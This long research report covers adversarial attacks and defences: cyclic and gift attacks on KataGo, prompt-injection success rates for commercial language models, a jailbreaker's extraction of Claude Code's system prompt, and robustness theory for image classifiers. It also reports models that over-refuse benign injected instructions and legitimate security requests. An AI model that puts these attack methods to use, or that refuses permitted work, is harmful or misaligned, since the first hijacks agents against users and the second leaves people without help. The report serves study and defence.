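From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of the program's self-play games from positions based on the cyclic attack. The share later grew to a few tenths of a per cent as players sent in other examples. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a version with only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it won 47% of games against the same version, now with 4,096 visits.

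Tseng and colleagues then trained two new attackers against the December 2023 version, one cyclic and one that used a different trick. In this "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, apparently predicting that it can take one back. Go forbids moves that repeat an earlier position of the whole board, so KataGo can't recapture, and a group of the attacker's stones that had seemed lost survives. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives the forbidden moves as an input. The gift attack won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits, well above the 64 this version needs to be superhuman, but it was much less effective when KataGo searched more.

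After the developer added positions from both attackers to the training data, the cyclic attacker's win rate fell from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker won none of 200 games. A third cyclic attacker, which built a larger ring, then beat the retrained program in 75% of games.

This last attacker needed 293 GPU-days of new training, compared with 1,098 for the one before it. That doesn't necessarily mean KataGo was becoming easier to attack. The researchers suspect the earlier attacker learned slowly because it had to work through a long series of KataGo versions and had settled by chance on a narrow form of the attack that was hard to improve. Still, after KataGo had trained on cyclic positions for well over a year, developing a new attack did not take much computation.

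#### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developer used only a small share of adversarial games, to protect the program's normal strength. Tseng and colleagues used a larger share. They started from the 2022 version and trained it with 18% of its games against a frozen attacker and the rest against itself. They then froze the program and trained the attacker against it, and repeated both steps nine times.

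Each new version of the program quickly learned to beat the latest attacker and could still beat the earlier ones, probably because games from every round stayed in its training data. It rarely won every game, though, even against such a weak style of play. Each new attacker also found another form of the cyclic attack, by making the inner group large or small or by building it in a different way. A person who knew how to stop one form would almost certainly know how to stop them all, but the program apparently had to learn each one separately.

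The nine rounds of defence, which trained the program to resist known attacks, took 282 GPU-days. The nine rounds of attack, which searched for new ones, took 5,114, about 18 times as much. The training also made the program somewhat weaker at normal Go. At 4,096 visits each, the 2022 version won 66% of games against it, although both were still far better than any human.

The final attacker had trained against all the intermediate versions of the program, an advantage that an outsider would lack. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained two more attackers that had never played those versions. These attackers won 81% and 91% of games when the program used 512 visits, but only 4% and 5% when it used 4,096. This is the best evidence that the defence helped, since the original attacker had won 97% of games against the undefended program at 4,096 visits.

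The improvement may not last against an attacker that trains for longer. One of the two attackers had trained with only about 5% as much computing as the program, and progress in this kind of training is hard to predict. The original attacker made little progress for several hundred GPU-days, then suddenly found a strategy that worked against a program using a lot of search. The attacker from the ninth round also won 36% of games against the December 2023 KataGo at 4,096 visits, although it had never trained against that program.

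#### A different network

KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on large rings. To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a vision transformer from scratch by self-play. With 65,536 visits, its estimated rating was slightly above the human record, and it won two of three games against professionals.

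The original attacker occasionally beat the transformer without any extra training, and a retrained attacker won 78% of games. The transformer also misjudged a ring on a board of 11 by 11 points, where distance should be less of a problem. A convolutional network trained in the same way was also highly vulnerable to the retrained attacker, so the weakness wasn't specific to transformers. These results make the developer's explanation less likely, though a transformer with many more than the 16 layers used here might still do better.

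The amount of computing this attack took is harder to interpret. Training a second copy of the transformer would take 563 GPU-days, and that copy could be expected to win half its games against the original, so an efficient attack has to take less computing than that. Retraining the attacker took 409 GPU-days, which is only somewhat less, and with its original training included, the attacker used more than four times as much computing as the transformer. The experiment is good evidence that transformers share the weakness, but a poor guide to how much computing an attacker would need to find it from scratch.

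KataGo's public training run has since switched to transformer models, according to a September 2026 update from KataGo. Judging by the experiment above, the new design won't remove the weakness by itself, but testing this requires training a new attacker against it.

### Training against a population

All of these programs learned mainly by playing themselves, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is part of the cause. A possible remedy is to train a program against a population of different opponents.

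Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, tried this in two small games. In one of them, Laser Tag, two players move around a grid and score by hitting each other with a beam. On average, a new attacker needed fewer than 15 million steps of training to beat a program that had trained by self-play for 25 million steps. Czempin and Gleave then trained programs against populations of 20 to 80 opponents, each started from different random parameters. Attackers generally needed more training to beat these programs, and more still when the population was larger, though the results varied a lot between runs. In the other game, using more than two opponents brought no significant improvement.

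The compute required grows with the number of opponents, because each one needs as much training as the program itself. With 80 opponents, the total is 81 times what the program alone needs. KataGo's training had already used over 20,000 GPU-days by 2022, so nobody is likely to repeat it with 80 opponents.

Larger experiments with fighting games give less reason for optimism. *Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, 2026), a Princeton doctoral thesis, compares training methods on *Street Fighter II*, using a test platform introduced in *FightLadder* (2024). Both players controlled the same character. For each method, the researchers froze the highest-rated program and trained an exploiter against it until the exploiter stopped improving. A program with no weaknesses would hold the exploiter to a win rate of about 50%.

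The table gives separate figures for programs playing on the left and right sides of the screen. The ratings use the same scale as chess ratings, where a player rated 400 points higher is expected to win about 91% of games.

| Training method | Training steps (millions) | Highest rating | Exploiter's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two programs that learn by playing each other | 46 / 46 | 1082 / 1164 | 96% / 91% |
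| Playing all past opponents equally often | 262 / 244 | 1079 / 1150 | 100% / 95% |
| Playing a calculated mix of past opponents | 176 / 161 | 1262 / 1517 | 97% / 88% |
| League training, which includes programs that specialise in exploiting the others | 647 / 630 | 1682 / 1503 | 94% / 94% |

League training took about 14 times as many steps as the simplest method and produced much higher ratings. On the left side, the league's program was rated 600 points above the simpler one, so it should win about 97% of games between them. Yet the exploiter beat both programs almost equally often. People could also beat the trained programs fairly consistently by playing defensively and using well-timed low kicks.

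These results are consistent with those of Czempin and Gleave, because a varied population could delay a successful attack without preventing it. Czempin and Gleave measured how long an attacker had to train before it began to win, while Ding measured how often the attacker won after training until further training stopped helping.

A newer test separates skill from exploitability even more clearly. In *FootsiesGym*, McDonald, Tsang and Kerr (2026) used a stripped-down fighting game in which no single move is always best. They trained five programs with each of four methods, then trained three exploiters against each program. One method, which keeps a program close to a running average of its own recent parameters, beat two ordinary methods in direct matches but lost to exploiters more consistently than any other. The population method, which trains a program most often against past versions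 that still beat it, did best in direct matches but was not significantly harder to exploit than the two ordinary methods. McDonald and colleagues tuned all four methods only lightly, so any of them might do better with more careful tuning.

Tests against weak or familiar opponents would have missed these problems. *For How Long Should We Be Punching?* (2026) warns against relying on the built-in opponents of *Street Fighter II* and recommends trained exploiters as an additional test that needs few resources. In *VGC-Bench* (2025), which studies competitive Pokémon, one program won matches against a player who had qualified for the world championships. Exploiters trained for three million steps beat each of the study's four strongest programs almost every time.

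### From games to other systems

The Go results show that being very good at a task does not by itself make a model robust. They are weaker evidence about how often other systems will fail. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. A single misjudged group can lose the whole game, and the attacker has many moves to set up such a group. KataGo also has to answer every move, whereas an agent that handles payments can refuse a suspicious request or ask its user, and its developer can limit what it may do.

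The attacker could also play unlimited games against a program that never changed, and nobody monitored it for unusual behaviour. An outsider attacking a commercial model usually has less access. However, Pelrine learned the attack from game records and used it on a program he had no special access to, so an attacker may be able to practise on an open system and then attack a closed one.

Tseng and colleagues see two ways to improve adversarial training. Engineers could find ways to produce varied attacks with less computing, since the search for attacks used most of the computing in the team's nine rounds. They could also look for training methods that let a model learn the general idea of an attack from a few examples, as a person does with the cyclic attack.

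Some defences for language models seem to generalise better than KataGo's did. SecPO, for example, resisted an unfamiliar evolutionary search well. But that search had only 800 attempts per case, while each new attacker in the table of Go defences had at least 293 GPU-days of new training. The attackers that beat the defended versions of KataGo also started from an attack that had worked before. A comparable test of a language model would take an attacker that had beaten the undefended model and train it against the defended one for weeks, instead of starting again with a fixed number of attempts.

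## How well deployed models now resist manipulation

Tests of commercial language models are much shorter than the attacks on KataGo. The companies that sell the models run or commission many of these tests and publish the results in system cards, long reports that accompany each new model. Published success rates for prompt injection fell steeply between late 2025 and late 2026, but the rates for a single model can still range from zero to nearly 50%, depending on who attacks, how often, and what counts as a success.

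### One attempt or a hundred

Gray Swan tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, with attacks it considered very strong. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the attack success rate was 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten, and 63% with a hundred. Opus 4.5 still did better than Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1, in a comparison where success rates reached 92%.

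If every attempt on every case had the same independent chance p of working, the rate after k attempts would be:

$$\text{ASR@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

With p at 4.7%, this gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The second figure is far above the 63% that Gray Swan measured, so the cases can't all be equally hard. A slightly richer model assumes that a share w of the cases can be broken, each with a chance q per attempt, and that the rest never fail:

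$$\text{ASR@}k = w\,\big[\,1 - (1-q)^k\,\big]$$

| Attempts per case | Measured | All cases equally hard | 63% of cases breakable, 37% never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 34.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% | 63.0% |

The last column uses w = 0.63 and q = 0.075, chosen to match the first and last rows, so only the middle row tests the model, which comes within half a point there. Real cases probably vary more gradually than the model assumes, and some of the "never" group might be broken on the thousandth attempt. Still, the fit suggests that an attacker who has failed 50 times on one case would do better to move to another. Customers can't learn from an average whether their own system resembles the breakable cases.

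For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic reported attack success rates of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15. Fifteen independent attempts at 0.2% would give about 3%, so the successes again seem to cluster in some cases. The fairer comparison is with Opus 4.8, which had a rate of 5.5% on the same test with the same number of attempts. The fall from 33.6% to 2.0% doesn't measure how much Claude improved, because those two figures come from different tests.

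### Human attackers

In a public contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran in late 2025, 0.5% of individual attempts to manipulate Opus 4.5 succeeded. That is roughly a tenth of the single-attempt success rate against it in the Gray Swan benchmark. Both tests used the same model, so the difference must come mainly from the attacks and the scenarios.

Even a 0.5% success rate allows many successful attacks, because the contest averaged almost 21,000 attempts per model. If the contestants spread their attempts evenly, they broke the most resistant model about a hundred times and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%, nearly 1,800 times.

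Wallace and colleagues later replayed attacks from this contest on GPT-5.6, and none worked. The automatic grader recorded one success, but a person who read the response found that this was a mistake. The contestants had written their attacks for older models, so this static test doesn't show how well they would do with a few weeks to practise on GPT-5.6.

### Five results for GPT-5.6

The published results for GPT-5.6 show how much the choice of test matters.

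| Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Human attacks from the 2025 contest, replayed | 0% |
| New attacks by GPT-Red on the contest's scenarios | Below 4%, averaged over attempts |
| Imitations of the model's own reasoning, placed in the conversation | 4.1% |
| Stored attacks, tasks and domains held out of training | 11% to just under 50% |
| Gray Swan's test, with 15 attempts (the Sol variant of GPT-5.6) | 20.0% of cases |

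OpenAI published the first four results and Anthropic the last. The seemingly contradictory results in the second and last rows could both be right even if the tests differed only in how they count successes. OpenAI's figure is an average over attempts, while the Gray Swan test counts a case as lost if any of the 15 attempts works. If attempts are independent, a 1.5% chance of success per attempt would produce a 20% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts, and a 4% chance would produce 46%. If successes cluster in a few weak cases, as they did for Opus 4.5, the single-attempt rate behind the 20.0% would be somewhat higher than 1.5%.

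The tests also differ in other ways. OpenAI's attacker was GPT-Red, which had supplied the attacks that GPT-5.6 trained on. That familiarity probably lowers the attack's success rate. On the other hand, GPT-Red could query the model and revise its attack before submitting it. OpenAI also switched off the protections that surround the model in its products, and Wallace and colleagues point out that this makes the rate higher than a real attacker would achieve. It is hard to say which effect is larger. Each company also chose which tests to publish.

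The 11% to 50% range in the fourth row comes from tests that OpenAI designed to be hard. Wallace and colleagues sorted stored GPT-Red attacks by how often they had worked on a defender, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held back one set of tasks from each area, such as web search, and kept all agentic coding tasks out of the injection training. GPT-5.6 resisted between 50% and 89% of the attacks in these tests. Some of the failures may be grading errors or cases with no clear right answer, which Wallace and colleagues say prevent any model from scoring 100% on some tests. But GPT-5.6 resisted only about half of the attacks in its weakest area, so attackers can still steer it there.

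The fourth row is more informative than the first two for a developer deciding whether to release an agent. It covers kinds of work that the training did not include and attacks selected for their strength, and a real attacker would look for both.

### Coding, browsing and computer use

The same model can be nearly immune in one kind of work and easy to hijack in another. VentureBeat gives figures from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, the attack failed in all 200 attempts, without any added safeguards. Results were much worse when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, with extended reasoning switched on:

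| Claude Opus 4.6 | One attempt | Within 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, model alone | 0% | 0% |
| Computer use, model alone | 17.8% | 78.6% |
| Computer use, with safeguards | | 57.1% |

The computer-use cases varied in difficulty. If they had been equally hard, two dozen attempts, each with a 17.8% chance of success, would have broken 99% of them, but about a fifth withstood 200 attempts. The safeguards protected another 21.5% of all cases, or roughly a quarter of those the model alone would have lost. An attacker with 200 attempts still succeeded more often than not.

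One possible reason for the gap between coding and computer use is that a screen mixes content from many sources in a single picture, including advertisements and strangers' comments, while a coding tool usually returns text from a known source. Attackers who train models have also had less practice with images, as GPT-Red's developers acknowledge. The Opus 4.6 figures don't directly support either explanation, because the two settings differ in tasks and attacks as well as in format.

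Attacks also sometimes succeed during coding. Digital Applied (2026), citing the system card for Claude Fable 5, reports that attacks that adapt to the model succeeded at a rate of 0.41% against Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts allowed at each scenario. The older Opus 4.6 had scored 0%, but it was tested in a separate round and the attacks may have improved since then, so the difference doesn't show that Claude got worse.

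In the summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic rates the models' resistance to attacks on agents as broadly comparable to that of Opus 4.8, although Mythos 5 had the best result to that date on a Gray Swan benchmark. The fivefold reduction is consistent with this rating because it amounts to less than two percentage points.

Progress is clearest in browsing. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*, published with Opus 4.5, called prompt injection "far from a solved problem". By July 2026, attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder. OpenAI had conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

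Zero failures in 129 scenarios is strong evidence of improvement. But even if the scenarios were a random sample of the attacks users will meet, the result would show only that the true failure rate is below about 2.3%, with 95% confidence.

### The newest models

Anthropic has released several models since Opus 5, including Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, from September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test that the company published. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as more resistant to prompt injection, which is a slightly stronger claim. Opus 5's results had left little room for improvement on some of these tests.

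Resisting injections is a different skill from refusing a malicious user, and Opus 5.5 shows that a model can do well at the first without doing well at the second. When Anthropic tested coding and computer use without its usual safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model evaluated. It also helped most often with legitimate security work and with work that could serve either attack or defence. Developers who harden a model against strangers' instructions shouldn't assume they have also made it harder for its own user to misuse.

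An outside benchmark and Google DeepMind's own research both show that attacks still succeed against Google's Gemini 4 models. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, gives agents long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, and tests whether attackers can steal data, plant ransomware or tamper with systems. PromptArmor says it is the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. The company sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in finding them, but a working attack is easy to check.

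In Kurakin and colleagues' experiment, a sibling model, Gemini 4 Argon, withstood 150 attempts by weaker attackers but not those by copies of itself. Successful attacks on the newest models may therefore be rare partly because the attackers are too weak, especially in benchmarks that reuse attacks written before those models came out.

### An attack on a released product

Most of these results come from tests that the developer arranged or allowed, but Claude Fable 5.2 also faced an uninvited attacker soon after Anthropic released it on November 9, 2026, the date given in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026). *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese technology news article written in an excitable style, reports that a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny had extracted the system prompt from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a little over two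 hours after the launch. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation.

Pliny posted the text on GitHub. It had 953,659 characters in 7,832 lines and included definitions of 128 tools. Anthropic had published an official version of the system prompt the same day, but it had only 31,881 characters, about 3% as many.

Extracting an agent's instructions is much less serious than stealing a customer's data or money, and the attacker here was the user, so this was closer to a jailbreak than to a prompt injection. But it does help later attackers, because anyone who has read the instructions knows which tools the agent has, what it has been told to refuse and how its developer words those rules. That brings an outsider closer to the adaptive attacker with full knowledge that researchers recommend for testing.

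According to 凤凰网, the leaked instructions also require Claude to ignore forged messages that claim to lift its restrictions, and to refuse to trade shares, transfer money or enter real passwords even if the user authorises it. On a connected computer, the command for deleting files is locked by default. These protections limit the damage from a successful manipulation even if the model doesn't recognise it.

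Claims of successful attacks can be hard to verify. SecurityWeek reported on a researcher who said he had jailbroken Fable 5. Anthropic examined his examples and concluded that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. The company also reviewed recent use and found no sign that anyone had bypassed its safeguards to produce dangerous material. Anthropic has the records needed to check such a claim, but it is judging its own product.

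### Refusing too much

The available evidence suggests that some commercial models pay for their resistance to attacks with lower benign utility.

AgentDyn provides the most direct comparison. In this benchmark, some third-party material contains helpful instructions that the agent needs to follow. Opus 5 scored 70.0% on utility, and GPT-5.5 scored 83.3%. Opus 5's lower score is what we would expect if it had learned to reject instructions in outside material too broadly. But an agent can also fail a task by planning badly or misusing a tool, and the utility score alone doesn't separate these failures from refusals. A better test would count how often each model reached a helpful instruction and refused to follow it.

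Reco, a security company, looked at how models avoid harm as well as how often. It found that Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 had nearly identical safety scores but behaved very differently:

| | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Responses that were empty | 61% | 1% |
| Responses that used a tool | 20% | 33% |
| Average length of a response | About 468 characters | About 1,423 characters |

When Opus 4.8 found an injected instruction, it usually pointed it out, explained what was suspicious and declined. Fable 5 more often gave an empty response, doing so 52% of the time in the prompt injection part of the test.

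Some of Fable's empty responses may come from separate classifiers rather than its training. Fable 5 has the same parameters as Mythos 5, a version for a small number of trusted partners, but Anthropic adds extra classifiers to Fable that flag topics such as cybersecurity and biology. In Anthropic's own apps, flagged requests go to an Opus model instead. Developers who use the company's programming interface don't get this replacement automatically, so if Reco connected that way, it could have received some empty responses because a classifier blocked the request. Whether the cause was training or a classifier, a user whose task included a planted instruction would be protected from the attacker but get no answer.

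These figures cover responses to attacks, so they don't measure how often Fable 5 fails ordinary users. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 very rarely refuse harmless requests in its standard tests. But such tests mostly measure whether a model will answer a question, and an agent has the harder task of deciding which parts of a document to act on.

The same tension affects people doing legitimate security work. According to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests in Claude Code much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones. For Opus 5.5, the company has temporarily set its cybersecurity classifiers to block more than it would like while it works to reduce false alarms. Neither example concerns prompt injection, but both show that developers have not yet found a way to stop attackers without also blocking some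 legitimate users.

### How much of this is due to adversarial training

Between releases, developers train a larger or better model, add attacks to its training, rewrite its instructions and put new filters around it. A falling attack success rate reflects all of these changes together, and only some comparisons can separate their effects.

The effect of safeguards is the easiest to isolate, because a company can switch them off and test the same model again. In the computer-use test of Opus 4.6, safeguards, not adversarial training, accounted for the whole fall from 78.6% to 57.1%. Safeguards also explain the gap between Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two versions that came out of the same training. On tests of attacking software, Mythos 5 does far better than Opus 4.8, while Fable 5 does about as well as Opus 4.8 because its classifiers hand such work over to that model.

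Companies often rely on several layers of defense to reach the lowest attack success rates. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny, who describes Opus 5 as the company's "least prompt injectable model yet". He attributes an attack success rate of about zero to the model's own training, injection detectors and Claude Code's Auto Mode. The 2.0% in the Gray Swan test may better reflect how well the model resists attacks by itself, but the combined figure matters more to customers who use the complete product.

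The effect of adversarial training is harder to separate from the effects of everything else that changes a model's parameters. Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-5.6 with GPT-5.1, which had learned to prioritize its developer's instructions but had not trained on attacks from GPT-Red or its predecessors. GPT-5.1 resisted only 5.2% of the attacks that imitated its own reasoning, and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. GPT-Red had produced many attacks of this unusual kind during training, so general progress alone probably doesn't explain such a large increase. But GPT-5.6 is also newer and more capable, so the whole increase can't be attributed to adversarial training.

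The steady improvement from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.6 is weaker evidence for adversarial training than it appears. OpenAI has used attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors in training since GPT-5.2, so every model in that series had some adversarial training. Training against stronger attackers may have made the later models more robust, better models may resist attacks more easily, or both. Results in areas held out of training, such as agentic coding, are ambiguous in the same way. A model could improve there because it generalised from attacks in other areas or because it understood its tasks better.

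Controlled experiments on smaller models, such as the SecPO tests and OpenAI's self-play runs, fill part of the gap. They leave little doubt that adversarial training works on language models, and it probably accounts for a substantial part of GPT-5.6's improvement. To measure that part, OpenAI would have to train a second GPT-5.6 without GPT-Red's attacks, keep everything else the same, and test both versions with an attacker that wasn't used to train either.

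## What robustness costs in accuracy, data and computing

Researchers can train the same small image classifier with and without attacks and compare the two versions, which would be very expensive with GPT-5.6. The version trained with attacks usually makes more mistakes on ordinary pictures, and it needs more data and computing. Theorists have shown that for some kinds of data, no training method can make a network robust without these drawbacks.

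### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, invented a type of data simple enough for a proof. Each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 features:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad\qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1)$$

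The first feature gives the right label with probability p, such as 0.95, and a small change can't reverse its sign. Every other feature is a random number from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the label shifts the centre of that curve by only a small amount, η.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. One weak feature gives the right label 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 is centred on 0.03 with a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. Naive training will therefore favour the weak features over the reliable one.

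If an opponent can change every feature by up to 0.06, which is 2η, they can shift each weak feature towards the wrong label and move the centre of the average from 0.03 to −0.03. The same change only moves the reliable feature from 1 to 0.94.

| Classifier relies on | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| The reliable feature | 95% | 95% |
| The average of the weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% |

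A cleverer classifier could combine the two kinds of feature, but Tsipras and colleagues prove a limit on how well any combination can do. If a classifier's error rate on ordinary inputs is at most δ, then:

$$\text{accuracy under attack} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

When p is 0.95, the fraction is 19. A classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs can be at most 19% accurate under attack, and one that is 96% accurate can reach at most 76%.

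The 19% comes from inputs where the reliable feature and the weak ones point to different labels. In 5% of ordinary inputs, the reliable feature is wrong, and the classifier is right only if it follows the weak ones. A classifier with a 1% error rate can misclassify at most a fifth of these inputs, so it follows the weak features on at least four-fifths of them. After the attack, the reliable feature is right and the weak ones are wrong in 95% of inputs. These look exactly like the ordinary inputs on which the classifier learned to follow the weak features, so it classifies at most a fifth of them correctly, or 19% of all inputs.

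More training data doesn't change this limit. Tsipras and colleagues also prove that, for a common type of linear classifier and a slightly larger η, ordinary training gives over 99% accuracy without an attack and under 1% with one, while adversarial training gives 95% in both cases.

The proof applies to data in which the most accurate predictions depend on features that an opponent can reverse. It may not apply to photographs. People recognise them very well and are rarely fooled by tiny changes, which suggests that a classifier can be both accurate and robust. Tsipras and colleagues answer that people do worse than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use fragile features that people ignore. Even if an accurate and robust classifier is possible, today's networks may depend on fragile features and lose accuracy when adversarial training stops them from using those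 features.

Ilyas and colleagues' relabelling experiment supports this answer for CIFAR-10, since a network that could learn only from fragile features still classified many ordinary pictures correctly. The effect of adversarial training on ordinary accuracy also depends on the amount of data. When Tsipras and colleagues used few training examples, especially of handwritten digits, adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy because the attacked pictures served as extra training examples. With the full datasets, it reduced ordinary accuracy.

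### How much more data

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied a case in which a robust and accurate classifier does exist but is harder to learn. Every picture in one class is a fixed pattern plus random noise, and every picture in the other class is the negative of that pattern plus noise. They chose the amount of noise so that a single training picture is enough for an error rate below 1%. If an opponent can change each of the d pixels by up to ε, the number of pictures n needed for robustness lies between two limits:

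$$c\,\frac{\varepsilon^2 \sqrt{d}}{\log d} \;\le\; n \;\le\; c'\,\varepsilon^2 \sqrt{d}$$

Here c and c′ are constants. For a given ε, quadrupling the number of pixels roughly doubles the number of examples needed. The lower limit holds for every learning method, and a classifier trained on fewer examples does hardly better than guessing when attacked.

An example shows why robustness takes more data. Suppose the pattern has 10,000 pixels, each +1 or −1, and the noise has a typical size of 5. The simplest classifier uses its one training picture as its weights. For a new picture of the same class, the weighted total is about 10,000, give or take 2,600, so its sign is almost always right. But the weights are mostly noise, and their average size is about 4. An opponent who shifts every pixel by 0.5 can lower the total by about 20,000 and reverse the answer. If the classifier averages 25 training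 pictures, much of the noise cancels and the average size of the weights falls to about 1.2. The same attack then lowers the total by only about 5,800, and the answer stays right.

Schmidt and colleagues studied pictures whose pixels are all black or white. Linear classifiers need many more examples to become robust on these pictures, but a classifier that first rounds each pixel to black or white needs almost no extra examples. Rounding erases small changes because no original pixel is close to the boundary between black and white. Athalye and colleagues broke a rounding defence for colour photographs, where many pixels are close to a boundary between two levels.

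Images of handwritten digits are nearly black and white, and rounding their pixels to black or white greatly reduced the data needed to classify them robustly. This helps explain why Mądry and colleagues did much better on digits than on colour photographs.

### Robustness that fades during training

In ordinary deep learning, a network's results on new data usually keep improving or level off as training continues. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that after a certain point in adversarial training, the network continues to improve on attacked training pictures but gets worse on attacked pictures it hasn't seen. They call this robust overfitting.

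The table gives the percentage of attacked test pictures that the networks got wrong. The opponent could change each pixel by up to 4 steps out of 255 on ImageNet and up to 8 on the other datasets.

| Dataset | Best point during training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 39.0 | 45.6 |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 43.2 | 51.4 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 71.9 | 78.6 |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 62.7 | 85.5 |

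The remedy is to stop training early. Rice and colleagues held back 1,000 of the CIFAR-10 training pictures, tested the network on attacked copies of them at intervals during training, and kept the version that did best. A smaller network chosen this way got 46.9% of attacked test pictures wrong, compared with 46.7% for the version that did best on the test pictures themselves.

Early stopping also eliminated the apparent advantage of TRADES, a newer training method. Researchers had regarded its reported error rate of 43.4% as a substantial advance over Mądry and colleagues' method, but with early stopping the older method reached 42.3% on the same kind of network. TRADES had itself benefited from early stopping, and its error rate rose to 50.6% when Rice and colleagues ran the training to the end.

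Of several other standard remedies tested for overfitting, only adding 500,000 pictures labelled by an ordinary classifier clearly improved on early stopping. Combined with early stopping, it reduced the smaller network's error rate to 40.2%. This result fits Schmidt and colleagues' theory that a shortage of data limits robustness. Larger networks also overfitted but were still more robust than smaller ones.

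### The best results so far

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, runs the same four attacks on every CIFAR-10 classifier and lowers a score if someone finds an attack that does better. These are some of its results:

| Network | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Naive training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues' method | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| MixedNUTS, which combines an ordinary and a robust network | 95.19% | 69.71% |
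| Current leader (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Another entry, MeanSparse, scored 75.28% on the standard attacks, but a stronger attack reduced this to 73.10%. Progress has been slower on harder tasks such as CIFAR-100, where the RobustBench leader classifies 75.22% of ordinary pictures correctly and 42.66% of attacked ones.

The leading network in the table has only about one percentage point less ordinary accuracy than the naively trained one, but it is also much larger and learned from 300 million additional computer-generated images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) made a fairer comparison by setting 186 robust networks beside published results for naive training. When a robust network and its naively trained counterpart had exactly the same design, the robust one was on average 7.9 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

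These averages include many older methods, so they probably overstate how much accuracy the best current methods lose. But many robust networks were trained on extra pictures that the ordinary ones probably lacked, which would make the loss look smaller. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks are on average 5.9 percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary network of any design, which reaches 99.5%.

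Bunzel also points out that the newest network on RobustBench dates from 2024. The stalled leaderboard could mean that researchers have moved on to language models, or that further gains have become too expensive.

### The computing needed to match people

The leading CIFAR-10 network comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of generated data and fitted a formula to the results. For training data of perfect quality, the formula is:

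$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training pictures. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the results. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow, while E stays constant.

The formula predicts that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%, about the level that Bartoldson and colleagues estimate for people. Reaching that level would take roughly 10^30 arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 Nvidia H100 processors. Training their own best network took over 10^21 operations, so the estimate extends the trend by a factor of up to a billion. It is more useful as a sign that scaling up current methods won't be enough than as a forecast of the computation needed. A more efficient training method would lower the estimate, and there is room for one, since each step of adversarial training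 with a ten-step attack takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary step.

To find out why accuracy levels off at 90%, three members of the team and GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 attacked pictures that their best network had got wrong. The three people classified about 64% of them correctly. Assuming they would also have classified correctly every picture the network got right, their accuracy on the whole test would be 90.46%. The team judged 727 of the 2,629 pictures to be invalid because the attack had made the original object unrecognisable or made it look like a different one. CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide, so a change of 8 steps per pixel can alter what people see.

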